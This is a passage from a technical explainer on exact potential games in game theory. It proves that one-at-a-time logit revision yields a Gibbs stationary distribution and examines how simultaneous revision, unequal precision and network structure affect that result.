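[uᵢ(b,d) − uᵢ(a,d)] − [uᵢ(b,c) − uᵢ(a,c)] = [uⱼ(b,d) − uⱼ(b,c)] − [uⱼ(a,d) − uⱼ(a,c)].

The left side is the amount by which j's switch changes i's incentive to switch, and the right side is the amount by which i's switch changes j's incentive. In the coordination game, both are 4, since a player's gain from choosing B instead of A rises from −1 to 3 when the other player switches from A to B. So an exact potential requires the players in every pair to affect each other's incentives equally. Luckraz describes the condition as the discrete counterpart of equal mixed partial derivatives.

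With three players and two actions each, the eight profiles are the corners of a cube and the four-cycles are its six faces. If the gains around five faces add up to zero, so do the gains around the sixth. When players have more than two actions, the number of four-cycles grows quickly, but Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, reports a shortcut due to Hino. We number each player's actions and check only the four-cycles in which both players switch between consecutive actions, because the equation for any other four-cycle is a sum of these equations.

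### Common interest with side payments

The payoff uᵢ and the potential Φ change by the same amount when player i switches. Their difference therefore does not depend on her action, and we can write

uᵢ(x) = Φ(x) + wᵢ(x₋ᵢ),

where wᵢ depends only on what the others do. Conversely, any game with payoffs of this form has Φ as an exact potential, because wᵢ cancels whenever player i compares her actions. So an exact potential game is a common-interest game, in which everyone receives Φ, plus a side payment to each player that she cannot influence.

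In the coordination game, each player receives a side payment of 4 if the other player chooses A and 0 if the other chooses B. A player at (A,A) gets 1 + 4 = 5, and a player at (B,B) gets 3 + 0 = 3. The side payments make (A,A) better for both players, but neither has any reason to consider how her own action affects the other's side payment.

"Common interest" can therefore be misleading. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If Φ is set to 0 when both cooperate, it is 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. Each player's side payment is 3 if the other cooperates and −2 if the other defects. The players act as if they were jointly maximising Φ, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

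Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call payoff terms of this kind nonstrategic. Changing these terms never moves an equilibrium, but it does change how good the equilibria are. They prove that a suitable choice of nonstrategic terms can make the Nash equilibria coincide with the Pareto-optimal profiles, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

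### Congestion games

In a congestion game, players choose among shared facilities, such as the roads that make up a route, and the payoff from a facility depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. If a facility r gives each user a payoff cᵣ(m) when m players use it, and nᵣ is the current number of users, then

Φ = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)].

Each facility's sum adds up the payoffs its users would get on arrival if they arrived one by one. A player who leaves a facility removes the last term of its sum, which is exactly the payoff she was getting. When she joins another facility, she adds a term to its sum equal to her new payoff.

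For example, three drivers choose between a bridge, which takes 10 minutes for one car, 20 for two and 30 for three, and a detour, which always takes 18 minutes. With two cars on the bridge, Φ is −(10 + 20 + 18) = −48. If one bridge driver switches to the detour, she saves 2 minutes, and Φ rises by 2 to −(10 + 18 + 18) = −46. Her switch also saves the other bridge driver 10 minutes, which the change in Φ does not include, so total travel time falls by 12 minutes, from 58 to 46.

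The drivers may differ in how much they like each road by fixed amounts, because we can add these amounts to Φ. But they must all respond to traffic in the same way. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) studies games where each player chooses one facility and her payoff falls with crowding at a rate of her own. These games still have an equilibrium without randomisation, and some sequence of best replies leads to one from any starting point. But other sequences of best replies can cycle. If every player who moves in a cycle gains, the gains add up to more than zero. An exact potential would require them to add up to zero, so a game with such a cycle doesn't have one.

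### Pairwise interactions

Exact potentials also arise when players on a network interact in pairs. Suppose that player i gets hᵢ(xᵢ) from her own action, plus vᵢⱼ(xᵢ,xⱼ) from each neighbour j, and that j gets the same vᵢⱼ from the match. Then

Φ(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ vᵢⱼ(xᵢ,xⱼ),

where the second sum includes each linked pair once. If player i switches, only her own term and her own links change, and each of them appears once in her payoff and once in Φ. The sum of all payoffs would not work as a potential, because it counts every link twice.

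The partners' payoffs may also differ by side payments. In the stag hunt, mismatched hunters get 0 and 4, but the pair still has a potential. If four hunters stand in a ring and each chooses one action to play against both neighbours, the game's potential is the sum of the potentials of the four links. It is 4 when everyone hunts stag and 12 when everyone hunts hare.

Takashi Ui showed in 2000, as Sandholm recounts, that every exact potential game has a similar structure if we allow groups larger than pairs. Each group has a term that depends only on its members' actions and is added equally to every member's payoff. The potential is the sum of these terms. *Graphical Potential Games*, a 2015 note on games played over networks, lists coordination, lattice, congestion and party-affiliation games among the standard classes of potential games.

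### Three players on a line

A small change in how people respond to their neighbours can destroy the potential. Blume and Durlauf (2003), in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, place three players in a row, so that player 2 has two neighbours while players 1 and 3 have only player 2. Each chooses −1 or +1, and player i gets

h·xᵢ + J·xᵢ·(average of her neighbours' actions).

The number h measures a player's private preference for +1, and J measures the player's wish to conform. A player who switches from −1 to +1 therefore gains 2(h + J × the average of the neighbours' choices).

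Start with everyone at −1, and let players 1 and 2 switch to +1 while player 3 stays put.

- If player 1 goes first, her only neighbour is at −1, so she gains 2(h − J). Player 2 then has one neighbour at +1 and one at −1, which average to zero, so he gains 2h. The total is 4h − 2J.
- If player 2 goes first, both of his neighbours are at −1, and he gains 2(h − J). Player 1's only neighbour is then at +1, so she gains 2(h + J). The total is 4h.

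The totals agree only if J = 0, so this game has no exact potential whenever the players influence one another. This is because player 2 is player 1's entire neighbourhood, while player 1 is only half of player 2's. Player 2's switch therefore changes player 1's incentive by 4J, but player 1's switch changes player 2's by only 2J.

On a circle everyone has two neighbours, so influence is equal and the game again has a potential. Blume and Durlauf find that averaging on a connected network is compatible with a potential only if everyone has the same number of neighbours.

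Summing over neighbours instead of averaging fixes this. If player 1 goes first, the gains are still 2(h − J) and 2h. If player 2 goes first, player 2 now gains 2(h − 2J) and player 1 gains 2(h + J), so the total is 4h − 2J in either order. The game is now a pairwise interaction with potential h Σ xᵢ + J Σ xᵢxⱼ, where the second sum runs over linked pairs. This potential is exact on any network.

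Blume and Durlauf point out that summing makes people with more neighbours put more weight on conforming, which may or may not be desirable. Under logit choice with the same β, a player with fifty neighbours who all agree deviates from them far less often than a player with one neighbour does, because she loses much more by deviating. Whether people with many neighbours behave this way is an empirical question, and the convenience of having a potential is not evidence that they do.

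Differences in precision can have the same effect, because the logit rule depends on payoffs only through their product with β. If Jᵢⱼ is the weight player i puts on agreeing with j, and βᵢ is player i's precision, Blume and Durlauf's condition for a Gibbs distribution is βᵢJᵢⱼ = βⱼJⱼᵢ. Averaging on the line would satisfy this condition if player 2 were twice as precise as players 1 and 3.

### How restrictive the condition is

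A game with n players and k actions each has n·kⁿ payoffs. If the game has an exact potential, kⁿ values of Φ and kⁿ⁻¹ side payments for each player determine all of them. Adding a constant to Φ and subtracting it from every side payment leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the space of these games has dimension kⁿ + n·kⁿ⁻¹ − 1. Sandholm gives this dimension and credits the observation to Monderer and Shapley.

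For two players with two actions each, exact potential games form a 7-dimensional subspace of the 8-dimensional space of payoffs, so a single equation separates them from the rest. Symmetric games like the stag hunt satisfy it automatically. Exact potential games occupy 19 of 24 dimensions for three players with two actions each, and about 20 billion of 100 billion for ten players with ten actions each. Even one missing dimension means that a game with payoffs drawn independently from a continuous distribution has an exact potential with probability zero.

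Economic models do not have random payoffs. Sandholm's list of applications includes traffic, competition between genes, and Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce. If the market price falls linearly with total output, each extra unit from one firm lowers every other firm's revenue per unit by the same amount, so influence between firms is mutual.

Price competition requires stronger assumptions. Yildiz (2024) notes in his lecture slides, *Potential Games*, that it yields a potential only if demand is linear and symmetric. Symmetry means that a higher price at one firm sends as many customers to a second firm as the same rise at the second would send to the first. This is a substantial assumption, because a large brand and a small one need not affect each other equally.

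Differences between people can also rule out a potential. When everyone interacts with everyone else, Blume and Durlauf allow private preferences h to vary freely, but a potential exists only if all players have the same wish to conform, so a population with both conformists and contrarians has none. They nevertheless call the class of games with a potential "mathematically small but economically important". Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) call it "special but restrictive" in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, and ask how far its properties extend to games that are close to having a potential.

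Engineers can avoid the problem by choosing the payoffs themselves. If a group of robots or sensors has a common objective, the simplest design gives every agent the value of that objective as its payoff, and the objective is then the potential. But an agent might need to know what all the others are doing to compute its payoff from each action. In *Potential Games Design Using Local Information*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) look for payoffs that depend only on an agent's own action and those of the neighbours it can communicate with. They reduce the question to whether a set of linear equations has a solution.

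Local payoffs can have the objective as their exact potential only if the effect of each agent's switch on the objective does not depend on agents outside her neighbourhood. In their example, three robots must gather at one point in a room, and the objective is the number that have arrived. A robot's arrival adds one to this number wherever the others are, so local payoffs are easy to find. If the objective instead rewarded two robots for standing together and those two could not communicate, no local payoffs would have it as their exact potential.

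## Why one-at-a-time logit revision has a Gibbs stationary distribution

Under logit choice, a player's log-odds between two actions equal β times the payoff difference. In a game with an exact potential, that payoff difference equals the change in Φ. The proof uses both facts to compare the probability of a switch with the probability of its reversal.

### The transition matrix

Suppose that at each step player i gets the chance to revise with probability qᵢ. These probabilities are positive and add up to 1. So far they have all been equal, but the proof does not need that. Write pᵢ(a | x₋ᵢ) for the logit probability that player i chooses a when the others play x₋ᵢ:

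pᵢ(a | x₋ᵢ) = exp(βuᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)) / Σ_c exp(βuᵢ(c, x₋ᵢ)).

The transition probabilities between profiles x and y are then

- P(x,y) = qᵢ pᵢ(yᵢ | x₋ᵢ) if x and y differ only in player i's action,
- P(x,y) = 0 if they differ in the actions of two or more players,
- P(x,x) = Σᵢ qᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ).

The last line is the probability that the action profile stays the same, which happens when the revising player chooses her current action again. Her current action doesn't affect her choice, because pᵢ depends only on the other players' actions.

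The matrix below is for the coordination game with β = 1 and both players equally likely to revise. Each row gives the probabilities of the next profile, and some rows do not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| From | To (A,A) | To (A,B) | To (B,A) | To (B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(A,A)** | 0.731 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0 |
| **(A,B)** | 0.366 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.476 |
| **(B,A)** | 0.366 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.476 |
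| **(B,B)** | 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 |

For example, to move from (A,B) to (B,B), player 1 must get the chance to revise, which has probability 0.5, and then choose B against B, which has probability 0.953. The transition probability is the product, 0.476.

Like any revision rule that gives every action a positive probability, this process has exactly one stationary distribution in every finite game, with or without a potential. Every action has a positive probability under Gumbel shocks because the difference between two of them can be large enough to outweigh any payoff gap. An action whose payoff is D below the best of k actions has logit probability at least exp(−βD)/k. If shocks always lay between −0.4 and 0.4, two of them could differ by at most 0.8. That could not offset the loss of 1 from leaving (A,A), so players who started there would never leave.

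Auletta and colleagues find that in matching pennies, which has no exact potential, the stationary distribution gives each of the four profiles probability 1/4 for every value of β, because every column of the transition matrix adds up to 1. Most games don't have this property, but when a game has an exact potential, the potential gives a formula for the stationary distribution.

### The proof

A distribution π satisfies detailed balance if, for every two states x and y,

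π(x)P(x,y) = π(y)P(y,x).

The left side is the probability flow from x to y, which is the probability that the chain is at x and moves to y at the next step. The right side is the flow back. Stationarity requires only that the total flow into each state equals the total flow out, just as a town's population stays constant if as many people arrive as leave, wherever they come from or go. Detailed balance also requires the flows in the two directions between each pair of states to be equal.

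Take two profiles x and y that differ only in player i's action. The others do the same thing in both, so the logit denominator is the same for the switch from x to y as for the switch back. Call it S. Then

P(x,y) = qᵢ exp(βuᵢ(y)) / S and P(y,x) = qᵢ exp(βuᵢ(x)) / S.

Dividing the first by the second cancels both qᵢ and S:

P(x,y) / P(y,x) = exp(β(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x))).

This holds in any game. If the game has an exact potential, player i's gain equals the change in Φ, and therefore

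P(x,y) / P(y,x) = exp(βΦ(y)) / exp(βΦ(x)).

When profiles x and y differ in only one player's action, the Gibbs distribution π(x) = exp(βΦ(x))/Z satisfies P(x,y)/P(y,x) = π(y)/π(x). This is equivalent to detailed balance, π(x)P(x,y) = π(y)P(y,x). Detailed balance also holds when x and y differ in the actions of two or more players, because both transition probabilities are then zero.

To see that the Gibbs distribution is stationary, add up the flows into y from every profile x, including y itself:

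Σₓ π(x)P(x,y) = Σₓ π(y)P(y,x) = π(y) Σₓ P(y,x) = π(y).

The first step uses detailed balance, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible moves from y add to 1. The process has only one stationary distribution, so it must be the Gibbs distribution.

Blume remarks that the general stationarity conditions are hard to solve analytically, while the detailed balance conditions are easy. Each stationarity equation relates the probability of one profile to those of all its neighbours, whereas a detailed balance equation involves only two profiles and gives the ratio of their probabilities.

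### Where the assumptions enter

Because players revise one at a time, the other players' actions stay fixed during a switch, so S is the same in both directions. If both players in the coordination game could revise at the same time, the process could also jump straight from (A,A) to (B,B), and the proof would have to cover these jumps.

With Gumbel shocks, the probability of a switch divided by the probability of its reverse is the exponential of β times the switching player's gain. Exponentials turn sums of gains into products of ratios, so a single function of the profile can describe all the ratios. The players need a common β because otherwise the same rise in Φ would change the odds by different factors depending on who switched.

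The argument uses the exact potential only in the last step, to replace each player's own gain with a difference in a function that all players share.

The selection probability qᵢ cancels because the same player makes a switch and its reversal, so changing qᵢ scales the flows in both directions by the same factor. If q₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the coordination game, the flows between (A,B) and (B,B), where player 1 switches, grow by a factor of 1.8. The flows between (A,B) and (A,A), where player 2 switches, fall to a fifth of their previous size. The Gibbs distribution remains stationary. If a player's chance to revise depended on her own current action, the stationary distribution would change. For instance, players who revised more often while playing A would spend less of their time playing A.

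### The coordination game at β = 1

At β = 1, the Gibbs weight of each profile is exp(Φ), and the four weights add up to Z = 24.804.

| Profile | Φ | exp(Φ) | Gibbs probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.110 |
| (A,B) | 0 | 1 | 0.040 |
| (B,A) | 0 | 1 | 0.040 |
| (B,B) | 3 | 20.086 | 0.810 |

We can use the transition matrix to check detailed balance between (A,B) and (B,B). The flow from (A,B) to (B,B) is 0.0403 × 0.4763 = 0.0192, and the flow back is 0.8098 × 0.0237 = 0.0192. The flows match because the process is about 20 times as likely to be at (B,B) as at (A,B), but the transition probability from (A,B) to (B,B) is about 20 times that of the reverse move. The flow between (A,A) and (A,B) is 0.0147 in each direction.

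With a fixed error rate of 10%, the players spent as much time at (A,A) as at (B,B). Under logit choice at β = 1, they spend e² ≈ 7.4 times as much time at (B,B), because a mistake there lowers the player's payoff by 3, compared with 1 at (A,A). At β = 3 they are at (B,B) 99.7% of the time, and as β grows further, the probability of the profile with the highest potential approaches 1.

Each player gets only 3 at (B,B) but 5 at (A,A). Auletta and colleagues use the stationary distribution to calculate players' average payoffs in coordination games like this one. With the payoffs used here, and excluding the shocks, each player averages 3.14 at β = 1. Completely random choice gives an average of exactly 3, and so does permanent play of (B,B). Every noise level in between gives slightly more, with a peak of about 3.17 near β = 0.65, because mistakes sometimes take the players to (A,A), which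 they would not reach from (B,B) without mistakes.

### In what sense play settles

The distribution over profiles converges even though the players keep switching. The table shows the probability that the players are at (A,A) after a given number of revisions, for two starting profiles.

| Revisions | Starting at (A,A) | Starting at (B,B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.242 | 0.086 |
| 20 | 0.133 | 0.105 |
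| 50 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Knowing where play began helps to forecast it at first, but after 50 revisions it is practically no help, and the best forecast is the Gibbs distribution. In larger games, the starting point can matter for far longer.

Even after the distribution has converged, about one revision in seven changes the profile. A visit to (B,B) lasts 21 revisions on average, a visit to (A,A) about 4, and a visit to a mismatched profile little more than 1. Over a million revisions, the players would be at (A,A) about 11% of the time, in many short visits.

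### Players as Gibbs samplers

There is a second way to see why the Gibbs distribution is stationary. Suppose that we know what everyone except player i is doing, and we ask how likely she is to be playing a under the Gibbs distribution. This conditional probability is

π(a, x₋ᵢ) / Σ_c π(c, x₋ᵢ) = exp(βΦ(a, x₋ᵢ)) / Σ_c exp(βΦ(c, x₋ᵢ)).

Player i's payoff is the potential Φ plus a term that does not depend on her own action. With the others' actions fixed, this term multiplies the exponential weight of each of her actions by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Her logit choice probabilities are therefore the same whether computed from her payoff or from Φ, so when she revises by the logit rule, she draws her new action from the Gibbs distribution conditional on the others' actions.

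Suppose the profile already has the Gibbs distribution, and player i replaces their action with a new draw from the Gibbs conditional distribution given the others' actions. The joint distribution of the others' actions doesn't change, so the whole profile still has the Gibbs distribution. The Gibbs distribution is therefore stationary. This argument does not use detailed balance.

Given that player 2 is playing B, the probability that player 1 is playing A under the Gibbs distribution is 0.0403/(0.0403 + 0.8098) = 0.047. This matches the probability of choosing A against B calculated earlier from the logit rule.

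Statisticians use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, when a joint distribution is too complicated to draw from directly but its conditional distributions are simple. Players in a potential game carry it out without needing to know Φ, Z or even how many other players there are. Each player only needs to be able to compare her own payoffs.

Physicists used this process before economists did. In 1963 Roy Glauber modelled the magnets of the Ising model as flipping at random times, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. Blume brought the idea into game theory in a 1993 paper, using a model in which players on a lattice interact directly only with their neighbours. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* credits Blume's paper with the theorem that logit dynamics in a potential game is reversible with respect to the Gibbs distribution.

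Blume and Durlauf reach the same distribution from a static model. They specify the probability of each person's choices given everyone else's, and look for a joint distribution consistent with all these conditional probabilities, which they call a Gibbs equilibrium. It is a strange account of simultaneous choice, because everyone would have to respond to choices that the others are still making. Blume and Durlauf find the distribution more natural as a description of long-run behaviour when people revise at different times and can see their neighbours' current choices.

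The players' actions are correlated under this distribution, although their shocks are independent. In the coordination game at β = 1, each player plays B 85% of the time. If their actions were independent, they would differ 25% of the time, but they differ only 8% of the time because each player responds to the other's action.

Without an exact potential, no such joint distribution exists. Suppose that a distribution μ gives every profile a positive probability and has logit choices as its conditional probabilities. For two profiles x and y that differ only in player i's action, the ratio μ(y)/μ(x) must then equal her odds of choosing yᵢ over xᵢ, so

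log μ(y) − log μ(x) = β(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)).

The function (1/β) log μ therefore changes by exactly the switching player's gain, so it is an exact potential. Blume and Durlauf's game with three players on a line, who care about the average of their neighbours' actions, has no exact potential and so has no Gibbs equilibrium. The revision process still has a stationary distribution in that game, but at least one player's logit probabilities differ from the conditional probabilities of that distribution.

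### Kolmogorov's criterion and the converse

If a game has no exact potential, one-at-a-time logit revision cannot satisfy detailed balance with any distribution, Gibbs or otherwise. This follows from Kolmogorov's criterion, which lets us check whether a chain is reversible from its transition probabilities alone, without first finding the stationary distribution.

An irreducible chain is reversible if and only if, for every loop of states, the product of the transition probabilities around the loop is the same in both directions.

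For one direction, suppose detailed balance holds. Then P(x,y)/P(y,x) equals π(y)/π(x) for each step from x to y in the loop. The product of these ratios around the loop is 1, because each state's probability appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator.

For the other direction, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, construct the distribution. Fix a starting state z. For any state x, choose a path from z to x and divide the probability of following it by the probability of following it backwards. Two different paths to x must give the same ratio, because going out along one and back along the other makes a loop, and the loop products are equal by assumption. Each state x therefore has a definite ratio, c(x). If we extend the path by one more step, from x to y, the ratio gets multiplied by P(x,y)/P(y,x),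 so

c(y)/c(x) = P(x,y)/P(y,x).

Dividing the numbers c(x) by their sum gives a probability distribution that satisfies detailed balance.

Applying this to logit revision takes one more step. When a player switches, the ratio of forward to backward probability is exp(β × her gain), and when the profile stays the same, the ratio is 1. Multiplying round a loop gives

exp(β × the sum of the players' gains round the loop).

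If β is positive, this equals 1 for every loop if and only if the gains around every loop sum to zero, which is the path-independence condition for an exact potential. So when all players have the same β > 0, logit revision is reversible if and only if the game has an exact potential. At β = 0 the players ignore their payoffs, and the process is reversible in every game.

Blume states this equivalence in *Population Games* and does the calculation for potential games. Monderer and Shapley's test with loops of four switches also works here, with products of probabilities in place of sums of gains.

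We can also find the long-run odds between two profiles without calculating Z, by multiplying the ratios of forward to backward transition probabilities along any route between them. From (A,A) to (B,B) through (A,B), the first ratio is 0.1345/0.3655 = 0.368 and the second is 0.4763/0.0237 = 20.1. Their product is 7.39, or e², which matches the Gibbs formula.

### Playing the record backwards

Blume and Durlauf describe reversibility in terms of a process that already has its stationary distribution. If the process satisfies detailed balance, any stretch of its history is exactly as likely as the same stretch in reverse order, so no one could tell from a recording of the coordination game, however long, whether it was running forwards or backwards.

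In matching pennies, the gains around a loop of switches don't cancel. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Suppose both players show heads. Player 2 wants to mismatch, so she gains 2 by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains 2 by switching to tails as well, player 2 gains 2 by going back to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by doing the same. The gains add up to 8, so at β = 1 the players are e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times as likely to make these four switches in a row as to make the four reverse switches.

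The stationary distribution still gives each profile probability 1/4. At every step of the loop, the flow is 0.110 in the profitable direction and 0.015 in the other. Each profile gains as much probability from the one before it as it loses to the one after it, so the distribution stays the same even though play tends to circulate. Profitable moves would outnumber the reverse moves by 7.4 to 1, so an observer could tell whether a recording of play was running forwards or backwards.

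In principle, then, a long record of play contains evidence about whether the game has a potential. Blume and Durlauf point out a second sign for games where players care only about their neighbours. Under a Gibbs distribution, once we know what a player's neighbours are doing, the actions of players further away don't help us predict hers, because her conditional choice probabilities are logit and depend only on her own payoffs. If data from such a game showed that a player's action still depended on distant players after accounting for her neighbours' actions, a Gibbs distribution could not describe the data.

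### Larger groups

On a network, the potential is a sum over links, so the Gibbs weight of a profile is a product over links. A moderate preference for one equilibrium in a single pair can therefore become a very strong one in a group. In the ring of four hunters, the potential is 12 if everyone hunts hare and 4 if everyone hunts stag. At β = 1, the all-hare profile is therefore e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times as likely as the all-stag profile, compared with 7.4 times for a single pair. Normalizing the weights of all sixteen profiles gives stationary probabilities of 98.8% for all-hare and 0.03% for all-stag.

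Blume shows that in coordination games the potential is highest when everyone plays the risk-dominant action, whatever the shape of the network. In games where neighbours want to differ, the shape matters. If each mismatched link adds 1 to the potential, a star of one central player and four others has a maximum potential of 4, reached when the centre plays one action and everyone else plays the other. A triangle of three players has a maximum of only 2, since two of them must play the same action. Six of the triangle's eight profiles reach this maximum, and at β = 1 each has a probability of about 16%.

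Many models of large populations track only how many people play each action. Blume's treatment of potential games does this, and his formula for the stationary distribution has an extra factor in front of the exponential because several action profiles can have the same head count and we must add their probabilities.

The number of action profiles that produce the same count of +1 players can greatly affect how often that count occurs. Suppose that ten people each choose −1 or +1, and that each person's payoff is her own action times the average action of the other nine. This is a case of Blume and Durlauf's model in which everyone interacts with everyone else. The potential is 5 if all ten play +1, and −5/9 if they split evenly. At β = 1, unanimous +1 is therefore about 259 times as likely as any particular even split. But there are 252 ways to split ten people evenly, so an observer who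 only counts the people playing +1 will see five almost as often as ten. At β = 2, she will see ten about 265 times as often as five.

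## What the result requires of timing, shocks and noise levels

A Gibbs distribution requires more than an exact potential. The proof also assumes that players revise one at a time, with the same precision and with new shocks at each revision. It further assumes that a player's chance to revise does not depend on their own current action, that players compare all their actions at once, and that they correctly observe what the others are doing. In this section, the game keeps its exact potential while these assumptions change one at a time. Some changes only alter the potential in the Gibbs formula. Others invalidate the formula but leave the process reversible, and some invalidate the formula and make the process nonreversible.

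### Everyone revises at once

Suppose both players in the coordination game revise at every step, each by logit choice against the other's last action. From (A,B), player 1 will probably switch to B and player 2 to A. At β = 1 the next profile is (B,A) with probability 0.696, so the players can fail to coordinate for several steps.

Player 1's action today depends on player 2's action yesterday, which depended on player 1's the day before. Player 2's action today belongs to a separate chain of responses that never touches this one. In the long run, the players' current actions are therefore independent. If each plays A with probability p, then p must satisfy

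p = 0.731p + 0.047(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.150.

| Profile | One at a time | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0.110 | 0.022 |
| (A,B) | 0.040 | 0.127 |
| (B,A) | 0.040 | 0.127 |
| (B,B) | 0.810 | 0.723 |

Each player plays A 15% of the time under both rules, but simultaneous revision raises the rate of mismatch from 8% to 25%. The average payoff falls from 3.14 to 2.79, below the 3 they would get by tossing coins. The process is still reversible, with a flow of 0.0016 in each direction between (A,A) and (B,B), but the Gibbs formula fails because (B,B) is 32 times as likely as (A,A) instead of 7.4 times.

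Auletta and colleagues give a more extreme example, a coordination game in which a player loses the same payoff by deviating from either equilibrium. Simultaneous revision then gives each of the four profiles probability 1/4 at every β, so the players mismatch half the time. If they revised one at a time, mismatches would become rare as β grew.

The same authors prove that simultaneous logit revision is reversible if and only if the game is a local interaction game. This means that its potential is a sum of terms, each depending on the actions of at most two players. To see why pairs are special, consider a link between players i and j that contributes φ(xᵢ,xⱼ) to the potential. When everyone moves from profile x to profile y, each player responds to the other's old action, so the link contributes

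φ(yᵢ,xⱼ) + φ(xᵢ,yⱼ)

to the exponent of the transition probability. Swapping x and y leaves this sum unchanged. Let K(x,y) be the total over all links. Then P(x,y) equals exp(βK(x,y)) divided by the sum of exp(βK(x,z)) over all profiles z. Because K is symmetric, detailed balance holds if π(x) is proportional to that denominator. This is a formula for the stationary distribution, though a less convenient one than Gibbs, since the weight of each profile is itself a sum over all profiles.

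When players revise simultaneously and three of them share a term in the potential, each new action is evaluated against two old ones. In the reverse move, each old action is evaluated against two new ones, and the two totals generally differ. The game in which three drivers choose between a bridge and a detour has no such term, because every extra car on the bridge adds the same 10 minutes, which is a sum of effects between pairs. If a third car instead caused a jam and raised the crossing time from 20 minutes to 50, the game would still have an exact potential, and drivers who revised one at a time would still follow a Gibbs distribution, but simultaneous revision would no longer be reversible.

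The two stationary distributions are closely related when the network is bipartite, meaning that the players divide into two groups with links only between the groups, as on a square grid or a ring with an even number of players. Auletta and colleagues show that the probability of a profile under simultaneous revision is then the Gibbs probability of the first group's actions times the Gibbs probability of the second group's actions. The average number of players choosing each action is therefore the same under both rules.

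In the ring of four hunters at β = 1, each hunts stag 0.36% of the time, whether the hunters revise one at a time or simultaneously. But under simultaneous revision, the profile in which stag and hare hunters alternate around the ring is about 70 times as likely, and the all-stag profile is about 1,800 times less likely. The two kinds of revision therefore produce the same average number of stag hunters over a long period, but quite different combinations of choices among neighbours.

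On other networks, even the averages can differ. At β = 1, three stag hunters in a triangle each hunt stag 0.56% of the time if they take turns revising and 0.33% if they revise together. Auletta and colleagues bound such differences in terms of β and the weight of the links one would have to remove to make the network bipartite. For this triangle, their bound is a factor of e¹², or about 163,000, which is far too loose to be useful.

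Most real groups fall between these extremes. Auletta and colleagues leave open what happens under rules that give each subset of players its own probability of revising together. In the coordination game at β = 1, if both players revise together in one step out of ten and take turns otherwise, mismatches rise only from 8.1% to 9.0%. Occasional joint revision therefore makes the Gibbs formula only slightly less accurate as an approximation. But the mixed process is not reversible, although each rule alone would be. Direct jumps from (A,A) to (B,B) are about four times as frequent as direct jumps back, and play returns to (A,A) mostly through the mismatched profiles. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer studied the separate question of which profiles survive as the noise vanishes, for general rules about who revises.

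With two players and two actions each, simultaneous revision gives independent actions whether or not the game has a potential, and even if the players differ in precision. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, use this to estimate payoffs and precision from observed play. In one of their tests, simulated drivers at an intersection without traffic lights each decide whether to wait or go. The fitted model predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. Letting the drivers differ in precision gave estimates of 1 and 3 and brought the predicted joint frequencies closer to the data, but did not improve the accuracy. Independence is also a limitation, because drivers at an intersection do best if one waits exactly when the other goes. When the data came from coordinated drivers, a method that allows correlation recovered the payoff weights with an average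 error of 0.017, compared with 0.043 for simultaneous logit.

### Players who differ in precision

Now let the players take turns again, but give player i her own precision βᵢ. The probability of a switch divided by that of its reversal is then exp(βᵢ × her gain). In the coordination game, consider the loop from (A,A) through (B,A), (B,B) and (A,B) back to (A,A). The gains, each multiplied by the precision of the player who switches, add up to

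−β₁ + 3β₂ − 3β₁ + β₂ = 4(β₂ − β₁).

By Kolmogorov's criterion, the process is reversible only if this is zero, so only if β₁ = β₂.

At β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, the players are e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely to go round the loop in this direction as in the other. Player 1, who is noisier, usually abandons an equilibrium first, and player 2 follows. The stationary probabilities are 9.5% for (A,A), 2.8% for (A,B), 1.6% for (B,A) and 86.1% for (B,B). No function of Φ alone could produce these numbers, because (A,B) and (B,A) have the same potential.

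In general, the game with payoffs βᵢuᵢ must have an exact potential Ψ, and the stationary distribution is then proportional to exp(Ψ). When the original game has an exact potential, the two players in any pair affect each other's incentives equally. Multiplying their payoffs by different precisions makes these effects unequal unless they are zero. So any two players who influence each other must have the same β, and so must players connected through a chain of such pairs. Groups that do not interact may have different values of β.

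Unequal precision can also produce a Gibbs distribution in a game that lacks an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley defined a weighted potential as a function Φ for which player i's gain from any switch equals wᵢ times the change in Φ, where wᵢ is a positive weight. For instance, doubling player 2's payoffs in the coordination game gives a game with weights 1 and 2. If βᵢwᵢ has the same value c for every player, the stationary distribution is proportional to exp(cΦ). In this example, that requires player 2 to have half the precision of player 1. With equal precision and unequal weights, the stationary distribution does not have the Gibbs form whenever players influence each other.

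In the conformity model of Blume and Durlauf, this is the condition βᵢJᵢⱼ = βⱼJⱼᵢ on the weights people put on agreeing with each other. The stationary distribution is then proportional to

exp( Σᵢ βᵢ (hᵢxᵢ + ½ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ) ).

Each private preference hᵢ influences the group's long-run behaviour in proportion to player i's precision. Making player 2 twice as precise on the line of three restores the Gibbs form, but it also doubles the influence of player 2's private preference.

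### How often players revise

The probability that a player is selected to revise can depend on what the other players are doing. It still cancels in the proof, because the others' actions are the same before and after a switch. A player may reconsider hourly when most of her neighbours play A and monthly when most play B, and the Gibbs distribution stays the same.

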